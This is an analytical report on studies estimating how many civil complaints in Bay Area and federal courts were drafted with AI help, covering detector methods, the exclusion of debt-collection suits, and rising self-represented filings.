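| Place | Debt suits | Companies suing | Share filed by the ten largest | Defendants without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
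| Santa Clara | 10,292 | 170 | 63.5% | 97.8% |
| San Francisco | 4,428 | 134 | 62.7% | 98.2% |
| California (21 counties) | 295,206 | 589 | 58.5% | 98.3% |

Six of the ten largest filers in Santa Clara are banks that issue credit cards, which filed 3,779 suits between them. The other four are debt buyers, which filed 2,753. The largest filer is the debt buyer Cavalry SPV, with 936. A few companies already filed most collection suits in 2021, when the National Consumer Law Center (2022) counted 225,582 cases in 16 California counties and found that 15 companies had filed 76% of them. A Pew Charitable Trusts study of California (2023) found that only a small number of attorneys bring these suits.

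Cavalry's 936 suits average about 28 a month in one county. A law firm handling that volume has little reason to write each complaint from scratch, since it can reuse one template and change the borrower's name, account number, dates and balance. California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act of 2013 probably makes the documents even more alike, because it sets minimum paperwork requirements for debt buyers. The Debt Collection Lab also describes "robo-signed" affidavits, sworn statements whose signers probably have no personal knowledge of the case.

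Filling in a template by computer doesn't count as AI-assisted drafting by itself, and many of these templates may well be older than ChatGPT.

### Likely reasons for the exclusion

The explanations that follow are inferences from how debt suits work, and the Stanford team may have had other reasons.

One likely reason is that debt complaints are almost all boilerplate, which leaves a detector little distinctive text to analyze. Copies of a template will also get nearly the same score, so a detector that wrongly flags Cavalry's template will wrongly flag hundreds of complaints at once. ScoreMix could handle a template that has not changed since before ChatGPT, because the old filings that serve as the baseline would also include copies of it. A new template is a problem because nobody outside the company knows whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it.

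A few companies could also change a whole county's result. If debt suits were 40% of Santa Clara's complaints, the ten largest filers would account for about 25% of all complaints, and Cavalry alone for 3.6%. If those ten companies had a chatbot rewrite their templates, the county's AI-assisted share could rise by 25 percentage points even if no other plaintiff changed anything. The usual margin of error would not reflect this, because a random sample of 1,000 complaints would include about 250 from the ten companies, and those might come from only ten or so templates.

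Counting debt suits would also make it harder to compare years. In 12 states and territories, not including California, suits by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in preliminary 2025 data, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. If no debt suits were AI-assisted and AI use in all other complaints stayed at 36%, an increase in debt suits from 25% to 40% of a court's complaints would lower the overall AI-assisted share from 27% to 22%. A reader might wrongly conclude that plaintiffs were becoming less likely to use AI.

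These are good reasons to leave debt cases out of a study of how people draft lawsuits, but without them the result no longer describes the whole civil docket.

### How the exclusion changes the headline

Let D be the share of complaints that are debt suits and a the AI-assisted share of those suits. If 36% of the other complaints are AI-assisted, then

overall AI-assisted share = 0.36 × (1 − D) + a × D

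If debt suits make up 40% of all suits (D = 40%) and none of them involve AI, the overall AI share is 0.36 × 0.60, or about 22%. The table gives the result for other assumptions, including a debt share as high as Oregon's.

| Debt suits as a share of complaints | No debt suits AI-assisted | Half AI-assisted | All AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27% | 40% | 52% |
| 40% | 22% | 42% | 62% |
| 52% | 17% | 43% | 69% |

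The first of these columns is probably too low. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts told The Journalist's Resource that she would be surprised if law firms were not using AI for first drafts in debt suits, and some businesses already sell that service. Her view is an expectation, not a measurement, and a firm with a working template gains less from a chatbot than someone writing from scratch. But because so few companies file most of the suits, the true figure could move from one side of the table to the other within months.

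The study therefore supports the claim that more than a third of the 2026 complaints outside debt collection show signs of AI-assisted drafting, but not that AI helped write a third of all civil lawsuits in the Bay Area. Headlines can easily omit this limit. Stanford HAI put its results under the subheading "A Third of Cases", and Focal News used "Bay Area Civil Lawsuits" in its headline, although it specified "non-debt" in its first sentence.

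Leaving out debt collection also affects the comparison between lawyers and people without them, assuming the separate figures for those groups leave it out too. Companies that sue over debts nearly always use lawyers. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 complaints, lawyers filed 900, 300 of them AI-assisted, and people without lawyers filed 100, 72 of them AI-assisted. Adding 667 debt suits would make debt 40% of the total. If lawyers filed all 667 without AI, the AI-assisted share of lawyers' complaints would drop from 33% to 19%. The share for people without lawyers would stay at 72%, so it would go from about twice the lawyers' share to nearly four times.

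### Employment, housing, injury and other disputes

The reported figures separate plaintiffs with lawyers from those without, but they don't break out employment, housing, contract, injury or civil rights complaints, where the shares could differ a great deal. For example, a court's overall share would be 36% if 54% of the complaints in a quarter of its cases were AI-assisted and 30% of the rest were. A reader couldn't tell from the total whether the quarter with heavy AI use consisted of evictions or employment disputes.

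Excluding debt suits also changes the mix of cases. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy, contract cases made up 50% of state civil caseloads in 2024, while injury cases and similar claims made up only 6%. The contract category includes most debt suits, evictions and foreclosures. If debt suits were 40% of the caseload, removing them would raise the injury share from 6% to 10% and reduce the contract share from 50% to about 17%.

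Shah and Levy found that the growth in self-represented cases in federal courts is in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, which hints that AI use may be highest there. Robinson told Law360 that many contract cases involve either self-represented litigants or frequent filers such as debt collection agencies, and that either group could be using AI to write complaints. If she is right, leaving out debt suits removes the frequent filers from the contract cases but keeps the self-represented litigants.

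### Small claims, family cases and court forms

California sorts civil cases by the amount at stake. Small claims court takes cases worth up to $12,500 from individuals and up to $6,250 from others, and "limited" civil cases go up to $35,000, according to a California Legislature analysis of a 2026 bill. Larger cases are "unlimited". A small claims plaintiff fills in a court form instead of writing a complaint, so the Stanford study almost certainly didn't count these cases. Ordinary people typically bring them without a lawyer, and a chatbot could easily help with the short description of what happened.

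Divorce and custody cases start with a petition, usually on a form as well, and the Judicial Council of California's *2026 Court Statistics Report* counts them separately from civil cases. The study probably doesn't cover them either. In Colorado, about three-quarters of the people on each side of such cases had no lawyer, so leaving them out may miss a large group of likely AI users.

Complaints on court-issued forms are harder to classify. The boxes a tenant or landlord ticks contain no prose for a detector to score, but the plaintiff may attach a page of AI-written allegations. If the team scored these complaints like any others, the form's printed text could mask the AI writing and lower the estimate. If the team excluded them, the estimate applies only to complaints drafted without a form, where a chatbot is most useful.

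The study also examined only complaints, so its shares do not cover defendants' answers or either side's later motions. A plaintiff might write a complaint without AI, then use ChatGPT six months later when the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case. The study would count the complaint as human-written, even if AI wrote everything the plaintiff filed afterward.

### The people whom creditors sue

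Debt defendants may be the largest group of people without lawyers in these courts. In Santa Clara, 97.8% of them had no lawyer, or roughly 10,000 people in under three years. Defendants don't write complaints, so including debt suits in a study would measure only how the creditors' lawyers draft them.

*One-Sided Litigation* (Johnson Raba, 2023) found that in California's most populous counties, debt collection defendants without lawyers rarely file the response that would let them take part in the case, and creditors win a judgment in 57% of cases. In the California study by Pew Charitable Trusts, people who formally responded were 55% more likely to have their cases dismissed and avoid garnishment. Some of that difference may be because people with a good defense are more likely to respond, but a chatbot that helped more people respond on time could still change many outcomes.

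A defendant's response can matter because creditors' paperwork is often wrong. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, defects were serious enough that the creditor should not have won by default. Another check found inconsistencies in 10% that called for a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors the creditor should have corrected first. A detector of AI-written text would not find these problems, because they are in the amounts and supporting documents and can occur whoever wrote the complaint.

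The same researchers tested an AI assistant for the court staff who review such cases. It cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34% on the requirements that involved the most searching through documents. The Stanford Legal Design Lab is exploring tools for defendants, including one that would help tenants complete the standard answer to an eviction suit and another that would help them ask a judge to reopen a case they lost by default.

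Researchers could look for the effect of such tools by comparing the share of debt defendants who file an answer now with the share before ChatGPT. A rise would not prove that AI caused it, since courts in some states have also been making it easier to respond. But the comparison would include people who use a chatbot only to decide which boxes to tick, whom a detector would miss because their answers contain no AI-written text.

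## Text tests of federal complaints, compared with the Stanford estimate

Two studies from the first half of 2026 tested federal complaints for AI writing, and both found less than the Stanford team found in Santa Clara County. Shah and Levy, who have the more recent figures, flagged 18% of complaints filed in early 2026, about half the Santa Clara share. But neither study corrected for AI text that it missed, and that alone could explain the difference.

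### How Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints

Shah and Levy, of MIT and the University of Southern California, collected 200 federal civil complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026. For each complaint, they picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and took the first document on its docket. They kept only documents labeled as complaints or petitions, left out prisoners' cases, and skipped PDFs with fewer than 500 characters of text. They removed the header that the federal records system adds, then ran the rest through Pangram.

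A complaint counted as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated its contents. This is a low threshold, since Pangram 3.3 labels text human up to a score of 0.25. A complaint with a few AI-written paragraphs can also count the same as one that a chatbot wrote entirely.

The intervals below are Wilson intervals, calculated from the number of hits. Shah and Levy also use this method, which works well when hits are rare.

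| Year | Complaints | Hits | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.02–0.7% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% |

The rise since 2022 is far too large to be chance, but the size of the latest increase is much less certain. The share grew by 7.5 percentage points between 2025 and early 2026, plus or minus about 7 points.

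Shah's website still lists the paper as a working paper, and no later edition with new test results has appeared. The research site SSRN dates it March 20, 2026. The copy on Shah's website cites a news story from April 7, so the pair edited it after March 20, but the filing figures in the abstract are the same. "Early 2026" therefore means roughly the first quarter.

### Who is missing from the archive

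The complaints came from RECAP, an archive on the CourtListener website. Federal courts charge for documents through their records system, PACER. When someone with the RECAP browser extension opens a document on PACER, the extension uploads a copy to the archive, where anyone can read it for free.

The people who install it are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and legal researchers. They have less reason to open a complaint written without a lawyer than one in a large commercial case, so the archive has too few self-written complaints. The 500-character minimum may remove a few more, because a scan of a handwritten complaint can contain little readable text.

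Shah and Levy could think of only one possible source of bias in the other direction, which was that chatbots might be telling self-represented users to install the extension or upload their complaints. They tried several popular AI tools and could not get them to do this.

They conclude that 18% is a lower bound if self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, as the Santa Clara results suggest. A rough calculation shows how far off it could be. People without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025. In the most extreme case, the 2026 sample would contain none of their complaints, and 18% would be the rate for lawyers alone. If 72% of the missing complaints would have been hits, as in Santa Clara, the overall figure would be 0.832 × 18% + 0.168 × 72%, or 27%.

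The sample surely contained some self-represented plaintiffs, so the real correction is probably smaller. Shah and Levy did not test those plaintiffs' text separately because the archive has too little of it.

### Measuring style in self-represented complaints

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, studies only complaints by people without lawyers, a group that RECAP under-represents. Its sample is 12,842 complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025 in civil rights and "other statutory" cases, the two categories where self-representation grew most after ChatGPT's release. The text comes from CourtListener, so the sample still depends on which complaints someone uploaded. *Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) presents the same research, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

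Cohen-Sasson did not use a commercial detector. The study measures three features of each complaint:

- how much sentence length varies, because AI text tends to have more even sentences
- how often the complaint uses words that AI models favor
- how varied the vocabulary is, measured as the share of different words in a short stretch of text, averaged over the whole complaint

Each of the three features gets a rank between 0 and 1, with higher ranks for text that looks more like AI writing. A complaint is AI-flagged if its ranks add up to more than 2.25, an average above 0.75. A complaint with ranks of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.50 would be flagged, even though its third feature is unremarkable.

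Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so some complaints in the older sample also pass the threshold. Cohen-Sasson subtracts their share from the share in the later sample. The net increase is 9.8 percentage points for all complaints, 13.9 for complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3 for those on court forms.

These increases are in percentage points, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. If the three ranks were unrelated, about 7% of old complaints would pass the threshold by chance, because (3 − 2.25)³ / 6 = 0.07. Adding 13.9 points means that about 21% of the newer free-form complaints would pass. This fits the paper's flagged shares for regional groups of federal courts, which include 14.9% for the Ninth Circuit and 33.3% for the Tenth. A relative increase of 13.9% would raise 7% only to 8%, well below either share.

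In one of Cohen-Sasson's checks on the measure, the quarterly results rise almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, but many things that grew between 2023 and 2025 would do the same. A better check is whether the three features appear together. The share of free-form complaints in the top 25% on all three rose from 2.08% to 8.31%. Before ChatGPT, such complaints were 1.33 times as common as they would be if the features were unrelated, and afterward they were 2.60 times as common. A gradual change in how people write could shift each feature separately, but a common source such as a chatbot better explains why they now appear together more often.

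The threshold affects the result only moderately. The net increase is 15.4 points with a looser threshold of 2.00 and 10.3 points with a stricter one of 2.50.

Some plaintiffs probably pasted chatbot text into the boxes on court forms, which could explain the 4.3-point increase there. If that increase came entirely from changes in human writing instead, and those changes affected free-form complaints equally, the increase due to AI in free-form complaints would be 9.6 points instead of 13.9.

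Among free-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones also cited more law, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. These counts include statutes and regulations as well as court decisions. AI-assisted complaints may therefore resemble briefs a little more than other complaints do, which would make the briefs in PhantomDocket a better guide to such complaints.

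### Georgetown Law's objections to the detector

The reply from Georgetown Law accepts that people use AI to write court filings. It mainly disagrees with Shah and Levy about whether AI explains why more people sue without a lawyer, a question that a text test cannot settle. But it also calls AI-detection software "a suspect research method".

One objection is that Pangram is a proprietary black box and that Shah and Levy support its accuracy with a single working paper, which did not test legal writing. Georgetown Law adds that researchers in Dublin found that benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how detectors perform in practice, because accuracy drops when the subject changes.

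Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, though they are full of legal boilerplate that might confuse a detector. This result largely addresses the concern about false positives, without requiring any knowledge of how the software works. Even if the real false positive rate were 0.7%, the top of the interval, it would explain only one or two of the 36 complaints it flagged in early 2026.

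The test provides weaker evidence about complaints by self-represented litigants, including the non-native English speakers whom Georgetown Law worries about. If self-represented litigants wrote 5% of the 800 older complaints, the sample contained only 40 of theirs. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such complaints would have about a one-in-eight chance of flagging none of the 40. The older complaints were also on the public internet, so Pangram could have used some of them as human examples in training. If it did, the test would underestimate the false positive rate for new complaints.

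Huang and colleagues point out that scanned complaints could also produce false positives, because software that turns scanned pages into text can insert symbols that AI models often use. There is no sign in the older complaints that this happened often.

Georgetown Law notes that detectors miss paraphrased or mixed text. That is a good reason to distrust 18% as a measure of all AI use, but such misses make the figure too low and cannot explain why detections rose from one in 800 to 36 in 200.

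The reply misdescribes the sample as 1,600 filings by self-represented litigants, and it adds bracketed words to that effect when quoting the paper's results. Shah and Levy sampled complaints from people with and without lawyers, and they believe their sample leans toward people with lawyers. The 18% is therefore not a rate for people without lawyers, and it isn't comparable to Santa Clara's 72%.

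Georgetown Law's warning against repeating the study with state records applies less to the Stanford estimate because the Stanford team tested its detectors on legal documents and corrected for the detectors' errors.

### Federal and state figures side by side

The Santa Clara column draws on Stanford HAI, Focal News and, for the exclusion of debt collection, KQED.

| | Shah and Levy | *The New Pro Se* | Stanford, Santa Clara |
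|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial courts | Federal trial courts | County superior court |
| Documents | 200 complaints a year, 2019 to early 2026 | 12,842 complaints, fiscal years 2018–2025 | Complaints, 2022 to 2026 |
| Filers | Mostly lawyers | Only people without lawyers | Both |
| Case types | Civil, without prisoners' cases | Civil rights and other statutory | Civil, without debt collection |
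| Detector | Pangram, any score above zero | Three features of style | AI text detectors with ScoreMix |
| Calibration | Old complaints, to check false positives | Old complaints, for the threshold and baseline | Old filings and filings with invented citations |
| Correction for missed AI text | None | None | Yes |
| Result | 18.0% in early 2026 | 9.8 points above baseline overall, 13.9 for free-form complaints | More than a third in 2026: 72% without lawyers, about a third with |

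Leaving out debt collection makes the state figure easier to compare with the federal ones. Federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake, so few ordinary credit card suits belong there.

### How much of the gap comes from method

If Santa Clara's share is 36%, it is 18 percentage points higher than Shah and Levy's 18%. AI text that the detector missed could explain the whole gap. The table applies the standard correction for a detector's error rates to their figure, using a false positive rate of one in 800.

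| If Pangram catches this share of AI-assisted complaints | The true federal share is |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% |

Pangram had trouble detecting AI use in filings that contain invented citations, so a detection rate of 50% is quite possible for complaints. Shah and Levy's low threshold for flagging a complaint is a reason to expect a higher rate, because it would catch complaints that Pangram normally labels as human. But they had no complaints known to involve AI, so they could not measure how many such complaints their threshold misses.

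Results also depend on the test's settings. One setting in the Stanford test flagged only 10% of the Santa Clara complaints, so a researcher who used it without a correction would have found less AI there than Shah and Levy found in federal courts.

The same problem affects *The New Pro Se*. Subtracting the old baseline removes false positives but does not add back the AI-assisted complaints that the measure misses. The standard correction divides the net increase by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 7%, a net increase of 13.9 points means 19% of free-form complaints are AI-assisted. If the detection rate is 50% instead, the share is 32%. Cohen-Sasson describes the measure as conservative about translation, light editing and research with AI, so the lower detection rate may be closer to the truth.

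### Timing, filers and case types

AI use was rising so quickly that a difference of a few months in filing dates matters. Shah and Levy's share grew by about one percentage point a month between the middle of 2025 and early 2026. If the Stanford complaints run from January to September 2026, they are on average three or four months newer than the federal ones, which would account for three or four points of the gap.

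Timing matters even more for people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* combines complaints from December 2022 to September 2025, a period centered on spring 2024. The closest Stanford figure is therefore the 19% for self-represented complaints in 2024, rather than the 72% for 2026. The federal increase of 13.9 points is about 5 points lower, and correcting for AI text that the test missed could close that difference. The comparison is rough because Cohen-Sasson chose the two kinds of cases where self-representation had grown most, but it shows no sign of a large difference between federal and state plaintiffs at that time.

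The mix of filers explains at most part of the gap between the Santa Clara and federal rates. People without lawyers probably file no more than about a sixth of complaints in either system. About a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara have signs of AI. The federal rate for lawyers is probably no higher than 18%, since any self-represented plaintiffs in Shah and Levy's sample would tend to raise the total. That leaves a gap of at least 15 points between lawyers in the two systems, before any allowance for differences in method or timing.

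Differences in case type could explain part of the gap. Federal courts hear patent suits, securities cases and Social Security appeals, which have little or no equivalent in a county court. If such cases made up 30% of the federal sample and contained no AI text, the AI-assisted share of the remaining cases would be 26%. This example is hypothetical because neither Shah and Levy nor the Stanford team has reported the AI-assisted share by type of case.

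Several modest corrections together can remove most of the gap. Adding 3 points for timing raises the 18% figure to 21%, and correcting for a detection rate of 80% raises it to 26%. If 26% is the rate for lawyers, and people without lawyers file a tenth of complaints and use AI about twice as often, as in Santa Clara, the total is 29%. A detection rate of 65% instead of 80% would bring that total to about 36%. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because the interval for the original 18% extends to 24%.

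### Do state plaintiffs really use AI more?

There are reasons to expect a difference between federal and state courts. Shah and Levy say that most federal district courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing, which might discourage some from using it or make them edit its output more thoroughly. They also expect AI to increase self-representation more in state courts, where procedures are simpler and the typical filing fee is about half the federal $405. But the fee is a poor explanation for a difference in the Bay Area, because they list California among the states that charge about as much as federal courts.

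The Bay Area's many technology workers could also raise its share, but the regional figures in *The New Pro Se* offer little support for this. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other states, had one of the lowest flagged shares, 14.9%. Because the circuit is so broad, Santa Clara could still be well above its average.

State and federal plaintiffs could plausibly differ by several points in how often they use AI, but the published figures would look much the same if they used it equally often. The detection method probably accounts for more of the gap than any other single factor, because a detection rate near 50% would be enough to explain all of it. Timing, filers or case types could each do so only under extreme assumptions.

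### What would make the figures comparable

The easiest test would be to run Shah and Levy's procedure on the Santa Clara complaints, with the same version of Pangram and the same rule for a hit. If it flagged about 18% of the 2026 complaints, differences in method would explain most of the gap between the two estimates. If it flagged a third, the difference in AI use would probably be real. The test should include several hundred complaints from before ChatGPT to check whether the rule produces more false positives in state court.

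The Stanford team could also apply ScoreMix to the 1,600 federal complaints. PhantomDocket may suit these complaints even better than it suits Santa Clara's, because it draws on Charlotin's database, where about two-thirds of the US cases are federal.

To find out whether plaintiffs behave differently in federal and county courts, researchers should compare complaints from the same place and the same months. The federal court for the Northern District of California covers both Santa Clara and San Francisco, so many of the same lawyers file there and in the county courts. Employment disputes would suit the comparison because plaintiffs bring them in both systems. Researchers should report lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs separately, and take the federal complaints directly from PACER rather than rely on what RECAP users happened to open. For a share near 18%, about 630 complaints in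 each group would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with more than 5 in Shah and Levy's sample of 200.

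## Court filing counts: are more people suing without lawyers?

More people are suing without lawyers in federal court. They filed 41,490 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, compared with a yearly average of about 23,200 before ChatGPT was released. Filings in California's state courts have also risen steeply, but the published counts don't show which plaintiffs had lawyers.

Clerks record every new case, and federal records also show whether each side had a lawyer. Unlike the estimates of AI writing, filing counts therefore don't rely on an AI detector.

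### The federal count

Shah and Levy used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases since fiscal year 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation, which can outnumber all other cases. One Florida court had about 196,000 self-represented filings in one year because of a mass filing.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Self-represented filings | Share of all filings |
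|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The 2025 count is 79% above the earlier average. Shah and Levy describe filings by people with lawyers as essentially constant, though their totals imply that the 2025 figure was about 7% above the average for those filings.

The shares are a less reliable guide than the counts because they also depend on how many cases lawyers file. The figures in the table imply that lawyers filed about 213,000 cases in 2023 but only 186,000 in 2024. If lawyers had filed as many cases in 2024 as in 2023, the self-represented share would have been 12.9% instead of 14.5%.

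A second set of federal records shows which side had no lawyer. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Almost all of the growth in cases without lawyers therefore comes from plaintiffs.

Cohen-Sasson counted about 2.8 million federal filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterward. The later figure is an average over nearly three years, whereas Shah and Levy's similar 16.8% covers only 2025. MLex reports that Cohen-Sasson's share had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025. Both studies use federal court records, so their agreement is more a check on the counting than independent evidence.

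The increase is also widespread. In 44 of the 50 states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from 2005 to 2022, a pattern that a new policy at one courthouse could not produce.

### Simple and complex cases

Shah and Levy expected chatbots to matter most in cases where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. To test this, they divided 86 types of federal case into "simple" and "complex" by how often people had handled them without lawyers before AI. They chose the cutoff so that each group held about half of the cases.

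The 48 simple types include general civil rights suits (51% self-represented before AI), foreclosure (31%) and employment (18%). The 38 complex types include insurance (5%), product liability (4%) and patents (3%). The courts publish fill-in complaint forms for types that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones.

After 2022, the self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely moved in the complex group. The gap remained when Shah and Levy moved the line between the groups.

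This is weaker evidence that AI caused the rise than it appears, because the case types were sorted by their share of self-represented cases, and the change in that same share was then measured. Suppose self-represented filings rose by 60% in every type of case, for any reason, while lawyers' filings stayed the same. A type with 20 self-represented cases in 100 would go to 32 in 112, a rise of about 9 percentage points, while a type with 5 in 100 would go to 8 in 103, a rise of about 3 points.

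Shah and Levy's court records suggest that the number of self-represented cases grew by about 88% in the simple group and 80% in the complex group. They report docket entries per court and per case, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of cases per court. Most of the additional cases were simple, but so were most self-represented cases before AI.

Self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide a delayed application. If Vermont is among the courts with detailed docket records, these suits could account for about half of the growth in complex cases.

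### More activity in each case

To measure the burden on courts, Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries, such as motions and orders, to their cases and counted the entries from each case's first 180 days. Complete records were available for 54 of the 94 federal trial courts, and those 54 handle roughly 80% of the self-represented cases.

The fixed period makes old and new cases comparable. A case filed last spring cannot have lasted two years yet, so a simple average of finished cases would make recent ones look shorter than they are.

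By the second quarter of 2025, entries per court from self-represented cases were 158% above their average before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases grew by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). The growth in cases alone would have produced more than half of the additional entries.

Entries per case rose from 16.4 to 24.3 in the simple group but barely changed in the complex group, going from 19.0 to 19.2. This supports the AI explanation better than the self-represented shares do, because sorting cases by their old self-represented share would not by itself raise the number of entries per case in one group. But entries also rose in cases with lawyers, so some of the increase may come from opponents' filings or from changes in how courts manage cases.

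Docket entries are also a rough measure of judges' work. A notice moving a hearing by a week counts as one entry, and so does a 100-page motion that takes a judge two days to read.

So far, the extra activity has not made cases take longer. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its usual pre-pandemic range. Shah and Levy also checked a one-year period, but they could not include cases filed in 2025, when filings were highest.

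### New plaintiffs or people dropping their lawyers?

Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to describe how a chatbot could increase self-representation. A person compares the expected payoff from a lawsuit with the cost of a lawyer or the effort of doing the work alone, and AI reduces that effort.

Suppose handling a case alone takes $5,000 worth of effort, a chatbot cuts that to $1,000, and a lawyer costs $10,000.

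| | Person with a small claim | Person with a larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff with a lawyer | $8,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected payoff alone | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Best choice before AI | Don't sue | Hire a lawyer (net $20,000) |
| Best choice with AI | Sue alone (net $3,000) | Sue alone (net $21,000) |

Filings without lawyers can rise because people sue who otherwise would not have, or because people who would have hired a lawyer file on their own instead. Only the first group adds cases to the court's docket. Filings with lawyers did not fall overall, which suggests that most of the growth came from additional lawsuits. Many people could still have switched to filing on their own, because new clients could have replaced those who dropped their lawyers.

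The additional lawsuits could also come from a few people suing repeatedly. In a preliminary check, Shah and Levy found that repeat filers explain only a small part of the growth, though they matched people by last name alone. *The New Pro Se* also cites the many first-time filers among AI-flagged complaints as evidence against that explanation.

### Did AI cause the increase?

It is hard to tell whether chatbots caused the increase, mainly because everyone got them at about the same time. If ChatGPT had reached Ohio two years before Indiana, researchers could have compared the two states. Instead, Shah and Levy can only compare recent years with the two decades before. They say they do not claim to identify a causal effect, but their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven".

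They argue that AI contributed to the rise because the self-represented share was stable for about 20 years, then rose soon after capable chatbots appeared. The increase occurred in nearly every state and mostly in cases that people can handle alone. They also tested the text of complaints and found that AI writing became more common over the same period.

MLex quotes Jason Tashea, who oversees technology and data at the National Center for State Courts, as saying nobody has shown that AI is bringing cases to court that would not otherwise exist. Consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and self-represented federal filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession and long before people could use chatbots to draft lawsuits.

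Georgetown Law makes the same argument with a larger number, a 42% increase between 2008 and 2012, which it says comes from Shah and Levy's own data. It also points out that simple cases tend to involve poorer people than patent or securities suits do. Economic hardship could therefore produce the same split between simple and complex cases as AI would.

The recession comparison shows that the economy can affect filing counts, but the recent increase is faster, at 52% from 2023 to 2025. Hardship also explains unrepresented defendants better than unrepresented plaintiffs. Georgetown Law notes that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers, yet the number of defendants without lawyers fell in federal court. Hardship can still lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure or a lost job. *The New Pro Se* found that the growth was not clearly concentrated among financially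 constrained groups, which is some evidence against hardship as the main cause.

Georgetown Law also says the upward trend began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In Shah and Levy's second set of records, the self-represented share rose from 12.5% in fiscal 2021 to 14.1% in 2022. But it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so that rise looks like a recovery from a pandemic dip. The share then climbed to 19.9% in 2025.

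Politics is a more plausible explanation for the increase in 2025, which was the largest of any year. The Trump administration cut back consumer protection and civil rights enforcement that year, which may have left people to bring their own suits. A federal court employee in Minnesota noticed a 50% jump in non-prisoner filings from around March 2025. The simple group also includes petitions from detained immigrants, over half of whom had no lawyer even before AI, so more detention would increase filings even if nobody used AI. None of this can explain the growth in 2023 and 2024.

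A rough calculation suggests that AI is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the AI-assisted share of federal complaints filed without lawyers rose steadily at the same rate as in Santa Clara, from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, then about 40% of those filed in fiscal 2025, or roughly 16,600, were AI-assisted. But filings exceeded the earlier average by 18,280, so AI-assisted complaints wouldn't account for the whole increase even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI, and surely many would have sued anyway. The calculation could understate AI's effect, since a chatbot can persuade someone to sue or explain the procedure without writing any of the complaint.

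The Vermont suits are the clearest sign that AI can help create lawsuits. Immigrants shared instructions online for suing in Vermont, which had a small, fast court. One widely read Reddit guide described asking Microsoft Copilot to write the petition, then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. But applicants already had a reason to sue because they were waiting two years or more for decisions, and a template shared online might have worked almost as well as Copilot. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national share by less than half a percentage point.

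### State courts

Civil cases filed in state courts across the country rose about 11%, from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023. Contract disputes drove the growth, according to Law360. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts, which collects the figures, told Law360 that nothing in the economy explained the rise in contract cases, so generative AI might be the cause. But Tashea, who also works at the center, thinks rising debts and defaults could bring more people to court.

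Preliminary figures for 2025 show similar growth. In 17 states and territories, excluding California, contract filings rose from about 762,000 in 2021 to more than 1.3 million in 2025, and small claims rose from 671,000 to nearly 1 million. Injury and property cases grew only modestly. The National Center for State Courts attributes the pattern mainly to debts and other financial disputes, and warns that courts have begun to fall further behind new filings.

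These totals are weak evidence of how many people sue without lawyers. Debt collectors file many of the contract cases and nearly always use lawyers, so a state's civil filings could rise by half with no increase in the number of people suing on their own.

### California and the Bay Area

California's civil filings have risen 59% since the 2021–22 fiscal year, which ran from July to June, according to the Judicial Council of California. Limited cases involve up to $35,000, and unlimited cases involve more.

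| Type of case | 2018–19 | 2021–22 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 225,258 | 221,816 | 299,534 |
| Limited, except evictions | 369,721 | 288,581 | 531,203 |
| Evictions | 129,206 | 73,191 | 128,894 |
| Small claims | 155,877 | 66,759 | 77,487 |
| All civil cases | 883,711 | 650,347 | 1,037,118 |

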